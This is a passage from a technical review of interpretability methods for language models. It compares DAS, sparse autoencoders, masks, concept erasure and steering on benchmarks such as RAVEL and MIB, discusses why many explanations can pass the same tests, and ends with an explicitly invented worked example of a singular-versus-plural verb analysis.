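| DAS | effect of swaps on the intended attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | effect of swaps on all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Mask over neurons | effect of swaps on the intended attribute | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| R-LACE | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
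| SAE entries | a probe trained on attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Principal components | a probe trained on attribute labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Whole hidden vector | no choice | 40.5 | 39.5 |

The table lacks a baseline for a swap that changes nothing. Such a swap would have a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 100, because the benchmark concentrates on prompts the model answers correctly. Its overall score would therefore be about 50. The SAE and the principal components scored below this baseline, and only the two versions of DAS beat it by more than a few points on both tests.

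The SAE also had disadvantages that later benchmarks removed. It had only 16,384 entries, and each swap replaced the hidden vector with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors counted against it.

The row for R-LACE is a rare direct comparison with concept erasure. Swapping the directions that R-LACE found, instead of deleting them, worked about as well as doing nothing. This is weak evidence against erasure as a test of whether a network uses a concept, since R-LACE learns which directions make the attribute readable without using the effect of a swap.

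Swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. Multi-task DAS did well with only 4 per cent of the dimensions, but it had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the model itself represents the attributes in each pair together.

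The isolation score can also penalise a correct feature. If a model works out a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, but RAVEL counts that second change as a failure.

### Letting a mask choose the features

A dictionary has no entry labelled "country", so a benchmark needs some way to choose among its entries. RAVEL used a probe, whereas the MIB benchmark trains a mask on the effect of swaps. As in Boundless DAS, each coordinate becomes a mixture of its base and source values, but here every coordinate i has its own trainable weight w_i, and the source's share of the mixture is

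m_i = sigmoid(w_i ÷ T)

Training adjusts the weights w_i until the model's output matches the causal model's prediction. Mueller and colleagues lower T from 1 to 0.01 during training, which pushes each m_i towards 0 or 1. The coordinates can be neurons, principal components or SAE codes. For SAEs, the researchers add the base's reconstruction error back after the swap, which removes one of the disadvantages SAEs had in RAVEL.

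In the three-number network, with z = −1 as the base and z = +1 as the source, the masked output is

y = −(1 − m_c) + m_c = 2m_c − 1

Training therefore raises m_c towards 1. It doesn't push m_a or m_d either way, because a doesn't affect the output and d is zero on both inputs. Whether the final mask includes a then depends on where m_a started, because MIB's version lacks the penalty in RAVEL's version that would push m_a towards 0.

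A mask over neurons can't select the misleading direction (0, 1, 1)/√2. It can select a and d together, but swapping both has no effect. The mask is safer here because it can select fewer subspaces, but for the same reason it would miss a real variable that lies along a diagonal.

### Where supervision helps and where it doesn't

MIB's causal-variable track reports the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B on three tasks. ARC (Easy) has school science questions with four possible answers, and "order" is the position of the right answer in the list.

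| Method | ARC: order | ARC: answer letter | Addition: carry | RAVEL: continent | RAVEL: country | RAVEL: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 31 (35) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Masked neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 33 (43) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 32 (44) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Masked SAE entries | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 32 (44) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
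| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 29 (35) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| No change (calculated) | 33 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The values in the last row are approximate and follow from how the benchmark pairs its inputs. For the order variable, one of the three kinds of pair changes only the answer letters, so a swap should leave the original answer unchanged. The carry is the same in both inputs for half of the random pairs (a quarter of all pairs). In RAVEL, half the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same.

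DAS is best on the order variable, averaging 76 compared with 63 for neurons and 54 for SAE entries. Its lead is smaller on Llama-3.1 8B, where it averaged 74 and principal components averaged 72. On the answer letter, swapping the whole vector gets a perfect score at the best layer. It must do so at the last token of the last layer, where the model is about to output the letter. DAS has an advantage on this variable because it works in more layers.

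For the order variable, swapping the SAE entries selected by the mask did worse than swapping the whole vector at the best layer in both Gemma and Llama, on ARC and on simpler multiple-choice questions. The mask could have selected every entry, which would have swapped the whole vector except for the reconstruction error. So either some of the information about order lies in what the SAE fails to reconstruct, or training produced a poor mask. The simpler questions provided only about 100 training examples, which may be too few to choose among thousands of entries.

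On addition in Gemma, DAS averaged 31, slightly below neurons and SAE entries, and all the methods scored close to the 25 that comes from changing nothing. In Llama, DAS averaged 54 across two kinds of input pair. It appeared to work in the middle layers when the inputs differed only in the carry, but it failed completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues think it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes along with the carry in the first kind of pair.

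For the sentence about Mary and John, MIB considers only four attention heads in GPT-2 small, which earlier work had identified. The causal model predicts the logit difference between the two names:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 · P + 0.768 · N

P is 1 if the signal for the subject's position matches the sentence and −1 if a swap has inverted it. N is defined the same way for the signal for the subject's name. Without a swap the prediction is 2.82, and inverting only the position signal lowers it to −1.19. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better.

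| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Masked neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Masked principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS again comes first, but its lead for position is negligible. The errors are also large. For the name, an average squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.44, almost as large as the change of 1.54 that inverting the name should produce. Some of this error may be unrelated to the choice of features, because the causal model predicts the same number for every sentence.

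Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is the most consistent method and that SAE entries are no better than neurons as units for locating known variables. The second conclusion rests on a fairer comparison, because the masks for neurons and SAE entries were trained with the same labels and objective, while DAS could also use the labels to build its features.

### Adding non-linear steps to DAS

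One team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task. Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two extensions of DAS. One passed the features through a small neural network during training, and the other used only tanh, a function that squashes each number to between −1 and 1. Both improved on DAS for RAVEL in Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
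| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| With tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| With a small neural network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. On the carry in Llama, the tanh version averaged 53, so it didn't improve on DAS.

Arad and colleagues, who organised the task, warn that a flexible map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The theorem on non-linear maps supports this concern. However, the simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, so flexibility alone doesn't obviously explain the gains. Repeating the training on a network with random weights would help settle this, but the shared task didn't require that control.

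### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, challenge the ranking from the other side, with a decomposition that needs no labels. They treat hidden vectors as clusters and describe each vector by the region it lies in and its position within that region:

h ≈ μ_k + W_k z_k

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are directions along which vectors in that region vary, and z_k gives the vector's position along them. The model, a mixture of factor analysers, also gives the probability that a vector belongs to each region. Shafran and colleagues modelled the hidden vectors of Gemma and Llama using between 1,000 and 32,000 regions with ten directions each.

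One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving a hidden vector towards the region's centre makes words such as "Museum" and "Association" more likely. One direction within the region promotes words about sports leagues, and another promotes words about committees and Congress. An SAE would have to represent the region and its local directions using directions that apply across the whole activation space.

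To test the regions on MIB, they trained a mask over the centres and local directions. The table compares the results with scores they copied from MIB. "Order" here refers to the simpler multiple-choice questions.

| Model and variable | SAE entries | Regions | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
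| Gemma-2, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, order | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, order | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Regions beat SAE entries on all eight variables and neurons on five. They also beat DAS on continents, but only by 1.5 points in Gemma and half a point in Llama. On the order variable, DAS beats regions by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama.

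The comparison favours the regions in one respect. Shafran and colleagues report training them on MIB's own training data, whereas the SAEs came from public collections trained on general text. They also report scores on the validation data, which MIB intends for tuning. The procedure isn't wholly unsupervised either, since the mask needs the causal model's predictions. The results are still good evidence that not every decomposition learned without labels performs as poorly on MIB as SAEs do.

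The best kind of feature also depends on the variable. When Shafran and colleagues let the mask choose only region centres in Gemma, the RAVEL scores barely changed, but the score for answer order fell from 80 to 39, not far above the 33 for changing nothing. A city's continent seems to depend on which region its vector is in, while answer order seems to depend on differences within a region.

In the three-number network, the two regions would be centred on (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), with no variation inside them. Swapping the centre therefore swaps the whole vector, including the unread coordinate a, which is the same problem the merged SAE entry has.

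Shafran and colleagues also report that 96 per cent of a typical region-based decomposition is interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs, but they tested the two methods differently. For a vector's position within a region, people judged whether its neighbours had something in common. For an SAE entry, a language model judged whether an existing description fitted the context. The difference in scores may partly reflect the quality of those descriptions.

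### Steering towards a concept

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, scores methods on how well they can make a model write about a chosen concept. Mueller and colleagues support their own results by citing AxBench's finding that SAEs do worse than simple steering methods.

Shafran and colleagues used AxBench's scoring system to compare regions with other methods. They had the model continue the words "I think that" while they altered its hidden vectors. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so a text that matched the concept perfectly but made no sense scored 0.

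Region centres scored about twice as high as SAE entries in Gemma. In Llama they scored about a third higher, except at an early layer. They also usually scored higher than the difference between the average hidden vectors for texts with and without the concept. However, the methods were not all used to steer towards the same concepts. Each region and SAE entry had its own description as the target, and a broad theme may be easier to write about than a narrow one.

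Two supervised methods, ReFT-R1 and prompting, did better than all the unsupervised ones. ReFT-R1 learns a steering direction for each concept, while prompting means telling the model what to write about. Prompting doesn't show where the model represents a concept, so how well a method steers a model is a poor measure of whether it has located anything.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

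DAS trains its subspace so that swapping it produces the output the benchmark counts as correct. This gives DAS an advantage over an SAE trained only to reconstruct hidden vectors, even though held-out data can show that the subspace works on new inputs. The method of Muratore and Mathis matches DAS on MIB without using the correct outputs, so training on the effect of the swap seems to matter more than knowing those outputs.

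This training can also exaggerate the effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the score for DAS is typically two to three times the score for swapping the whole hidden vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole that contains it. If the output responds roughly linearly to the change, then

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

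A part exceeds the whole exactly when the rest pushes the output back. This doesn't require the part to carry the variable more cleanly.

In the three-number network, for example, swapping the whole vector changes the output by 2. Swapping only along (0.71, 0.44, 0.55), the direction DAS favours, changes it by 4.16, and swapping everything except that direction changes it by −2.16. The extra effect comes from the training objective, since the network never produces an output of 3.16 by itself.

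The standard training loss for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the answer has changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, for movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction located just before the output and trained with this loss had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. They removed most of the excess by using a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the entire input.

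They recommend comparing every learned effect with that of the whole vector at the same place. This comparison reveals exaggerated effects, but not every wrong direction. In the three-number network, the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 changes the output by exactly 2, the same as the whole vector, although it leaves out c.

The comparison also makes most sense when the expected output is the source's own answer. For MIB's order variable, the expected answer can differ from the answers to both prompts, so swapping the whole vector should do worse than swapping only the order. DAS's lead there suggests that it has separated two variables. IIA is also less easily exaggerated than measures of effect size, because it scores answers as right or wrong regardless of how strongly the model prefers them.

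### What a fair test of discovery would measure

RAVEL and MIB specify the variables in advance. This suits DAS, but it doesn't test whether a dictionary can reveal variables nobody has thought of. It also makes low scores ambiguous. If Gemma has no carry variable, a method that correctly finds none still gets a low score.

The models are also small compared with those that companies now deploy, with the largest in these comparisons having 8 billion parameters. MIB leaves out questions that the models get wrong, so the results provide little evidence about how features contribute to mistakes.

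A test of discovery would need networks whose variables are known to the testers but hidden from the people using the methods. Mueller and colleagues did something similar for circuits by training a small model to use connections they had chosen. Researchers could do the same for variables, placing some along single neurons, some along diagonal directions and some in curved structures. The people using each method would then have to list the features they found and explain what each one does.

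The score should count both the real and the false variables on the list. In the three-number network, the correct list contains only c. A method that returned the variable a would have found readable information that the network doesn't use, and one that returned the merged direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 should get partial credit. Some networks should contain none of the variables researchers are likely to propose, so that a method can get credit for reporting that a variable is absent.

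A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of computation and the same number of labelled examples, counting those used to train a mask, then repeat the test with fewer labels. DAS would probably keep its lead when the researcher has guessed the right variable, and the test would show how often a dictionary helps her make that guess.

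## Choosing a method and wording the claim

Benchmarks compare methods on a variable chosen in advance, but a researcher with a new network first has to decide what she wants to know, because a method may score well without answering her question.

### From question to method

1. Is the information there? If she has labels, she can train a linear probe. If she doesn't know what to look for, she can read the entries of a sparse dictionary.
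2. Does the network use it? She can erase the concept and compare the damage with that from an equally large random change.
3. Where does the network use it? Activation patching can narrow the search from whole layers to components, and then to the connections between them.
4. In what form? With a causal model of the task, she can use distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace, or train a mask over neurons or dictionary entries.
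5. Is the explanation complete? Causal scrubbing resamples everything the explanation treats as interchangeable. This is only worth doing once she has an explanation that covers every step.

A researcher doesn't always need to answer all five questions. To learn whether a hiring classifier relies on gender, she can stop after the second. If she can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, she can answer the second and third questions together by patching whole layers.

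| Method | What the researcher supplies | Assumption about the encoding | What she changes | A positive result supports | A negative result supports | Answer on the three-number network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled inputs | A weighted sum reveals the concept | Nothing | The information is readable here | This kind of classifier can't read it | c or a, with no way to choose |
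| Activation patching | Pairs of inputs with different answers | The chosen component is a sensible unit | One component's activation | The component carries a difference that affects the output | It has no effect by itself, or is the same on both inputs | c |
| Causal scrubbing | A full explanation and a dataset | Inputs that agree on a variable are interchangeable | Everything the explanation allows | The explanation preserves average performance on this dataset | The explanation is wrong or incomplete | c passes, and so does c with a |
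| DAS | A causal model and pairs of inputs | The variable lies in a linear subspace | A learned subspace | Swapping the subspace has the predicted effect | The hypothesis is wrong, the search failed or the variable is non-linear | c, but other directions score as well |
| Concept erasure | Labels for the concept | Linear erasers assume a linear encoding | The directions that covary with the concept | Later layers need the concept, if controls rule out other damage | Later layers don't need it, or can rebuild it | z matters, through c or a |
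| Sparse dictionary | Unlabelled text, then a way to select entries | Few directions are active at once | Nothing at first, then selected codes | An entry tracks a pattern, and affects the output if an intervention confirms it | This dictionary has no such entry | c and a merged into one entry |

Most of the negative results are harder to interpret than the positive ones because they have at least two possible explanations. Causal scrubbing is the exception, since a bad score counts against the hypothesis being tested, but a good score may only mean that the hypothesis allowed few swaps.

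### Causal abstraction as a common language

Geiger and colleagues describe all these methods in terms of causal abstraction. A small causal model describes a network faithfully if intervening on the model and making the corresponding intervention on the network produce matching results. The methods differ in which small model they use and which interventions they match.

For patching, the small model is a chain of three variables, input → component → output. The question is whether the component lies between the other two. Let x be the base input and x′ the source input. Then

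total effect = output on x′ − output on x

indirect effect = output on x with the component's value from x′ − output on x

direct effect = output on x′ with the component's value from x − output on x

In the three-number network, changing z from −1 to +1 has a total effect of 2. The indirect effect through c is 2 and the direct effect is 0, so all of the input's influence passes through c. For a, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 2, so none of the influence passes through a.

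Concept erasure has a different small model, in which the output depends on the input and on a switch that is 0 normally and 1 after erasure. The researcher states in advance which behaviour should get worse when the switch is 1, such as captioning pictures of dogs. All other behaviour should stay the same. This model has no variable for the concept itself, so erasure can show that a network uses a concept but not how it does so.

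Suppose a second network outputs −z where the three-number network outputs z. Erasing z sets both outputs to 0, which shows that both networks use z but can't show that they use it in opposite ways. Copying c from a run with z = +1 into a run with z = −1 shows the difference, because it raises one network's output and lowers the other's.

Causal scrubbing reduces to the same kind of switch, for "scrubbed" or "not scrubbed", because nobody intervenes on the proposed explanation itself.

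DAS and dictionaries change the coordinates of the hidden vector before the intervention. DAS uses a rotation, which is exact because rotating back recovers the original vector. Principal components are also exact, and so is a probe if the researcher uses its direction as one coordinate and adds perpendicular directions for the rest. She can then swap the probe's coordinate between inputs to test whether the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is only approximate, because in practice none reconstructs every hidden vector perfectly.

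An exact change of coordinates can still lead to a wrong answer, because every rotation is exact, including the one that makes (0, 1, 1)/√2 a coordinate axis of the three-number network.

The theory also shows that a faithfulness score depends on how you compare outputs, which interventions you sample and how you combine the results into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and logit difference reflect different choices, so 0.9 on one isn't comparable with 0.9 on the other.

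### Why steering need not explain anything

Steering means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. A successful interchange intervention gives a researcher a way to control the network, but Geiger and colleagues point out that being able to control the network doesn't mean an interchange intervention would succeed. Steering can act on a part of the hidden vector that has the same value for every input, so an interchange there would change nothing. The coordinate d is such a part, so raising it can reverse the answer without showing how the network computes the answer.

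In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much a successful edit reveals about location. They started from an earlier method that makes Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A probe selects the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. The original edits worked much better on these heads than on 16 random heads, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

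Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to a version of the model trained for truthfulness without being limited to a set of heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. For five of these, the edit worked as well as training the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

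Training restricts where each of these edits writes, but an edit's strength depends on the output of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit to one head can use information from the other 31. The study covers only one model and one concept, but it is still a good reason not to infer location from a successful edit, since an edit can succeed even if the chosen head doesn't carry the information.

Steering doesn't identify a unique direction either, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small steering vector v changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the hidden vector. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the three-number network, J is (1, 0, 2), so adding (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) or (0, 0, ½) to the hidden vector changes the output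 by the same amount.

Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. In Llama-3.1 8B, they compared two vectors for sentiment, one computed from the difference between average activations and the other from the main direction of variation. The vectors were about 123 degrees apart but led to similar sentiment scores. Vectors that far apart might be expected to have opposite effects, so perhaps neither changed the sentiment much.

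### How many explanations pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations of a neural network that pass the field's tests. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1.

One study first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. It found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

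They also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to neurons that could carry its variables. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100 per cent. Because there were so many perfect matches, and both algorithms had some, the test could not identify which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

The problem grew with network size. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

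XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so its output is easy to match. A language model's behaviour is much harder to match, but the model also contains many more possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because among so many sets of edges some will add up to almost the same result. The proof does not estimate how often researchers will find such circuits.

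In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence of tokens. They extracted 75 circuits, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had noticeably different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

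They conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. They didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

However, different circuits aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and got circuits that functioned differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

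### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Choosing the smallest explanation sometimes helps, as when it favours "c" over "c with a" in the three-number network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that without such a rule, anyone can add an idle variable like "a" and get another faithful model. But finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general, as the paper also notes.

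Size can't always decide between two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two copies of an input bit, A and B, and an output that is 1 if either copy is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 reproduces the output on every input, and so does keeping only B and setting A to 0. These explanations are equally small, but intervening on single components shows that both are incomplete. For example, when the input is 0, setting B to 1 changes the real output to 1 but doesn't change the output of the circuit that contains only A.

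Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses to the problem. The first is to accept several explanations if each one can be used to predict or control the network well enough for the purpose. The second is to look for a single explanation by imposing stricter tests, such as requiring an account of the components that the explanation leaves out. The third is to accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results.

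The pragmatic answer works as long as the explanations lead to the same predictions for the researcher's intended use. "c" and "c with a" make the same predictions about ordinary inputs, so the difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the output. It matters to someone who wants to monitor the network by reading a, because an intervention or further training could change c without changing a.

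### Words that claim too much

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. They use refusal as an example. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she can claim that effect for the prompts she tested. Neither result shows that she has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreak attempts.

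Claims at the counterfactual level concern what would have happened on one particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can change an activation, rerun the same prompt and observe the result. Joshi and colleagues also place at this level the claim that no other mechanism would do the same job, which is much harder to show.

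In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that between 47 and 54 per cent used wording stronger than the evidence, depending on how they counted conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the classification, and the rate ranged from 34 to 66 per cent depending on the model. The rate varied because the strength of some words is open to interpretation. For example, "encodes" is one of the strongest claims under the study's coding rules, but only a claim of association in its checklist for authors. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figures measure wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

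*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that authors should state the assumptions that connect a test result to a causal claim, challenge at least one of them, and explain what would change if it failed. None of the ten papers in its main audit had a section on such assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common the omission is.

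### One case from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. The results below are invented, but each step uses a method from the earlier sections.

To find a candidate feature, a researcher compares an SAE's codes at layer 12 for sentences with singular and plural subjects, always at the last word before the verb. One entry is active on 94 per cent of the plural sentences and 3 per cent of the singular ones. She includes sentences such as "The girl that the teachers see" to check that the entry isn't responding to the nearest noun. So far, she knows only that the entry predicts whether the subject is singular or plural.

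A swap copies the entry's code from a source input into the model's run on a base input. The model normally continues the base, "Yesterday, the girls that the teacher saw", with "were" and the source, "Today, the boy that the teacher sees", with "is". If the entry carries only number, the swap should produce "was", which is neither input's original continuation. If the entry carries the next word, the swap should produce "is".

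She compares the model's scores for "is", "are", "was" and "were" on held-out pairs of this kind, in both directions. The predicted word scores highest in 71 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent when she swaps a random entry that is active equally often. When the subjects are both singular or both plural, the swap almost never changes the answer.

She then **erases the concept**, using LEACE to remove all linear information about the subject's number at the same layer and position. The model's accuracy at choosing the right number falls from 96 to 61 per cent, where chance is 50. A random change of the same size leaves it at 94 per cent, and the model still gets the tense right. But setting only her entry to zero lowers accuracy to 88 per cent, so other parts of the hidden vector probably carry number too.

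**Testing new inputs.** The swap works in 69 per cent of pairs with new nouns and 66 per cent with phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", but in only 22 per cent with joined subjects such as "the girl and the boy". She also trains a second SAE with a different random seed and finds a similar entry that gives similar results.

She could now report the finding in either of these ways:

| Overclaimed | Supported |
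|---|---|
| The model stores grammatical number in this entry, which is the mechanism for subject–verb agreement. | At layer 12, just before the verb, swapping this entry usually changes the verb's number to match the source and keeps the base's tense. This holds for the single-noun subjects tested but mostly fails for joined subjects. Other parts of the layer probably carry number too. |

"Stores" implies that the information is only in this entry, but the erasure results suggest that it is also carried elsewhere. "The mechanism" implies that she knows how the model computes the number and how later layers use it, but she tested neither. To support that claim, she would have to trace what activates the entry and which later components read it, then test the whole account with causal scrubbing.
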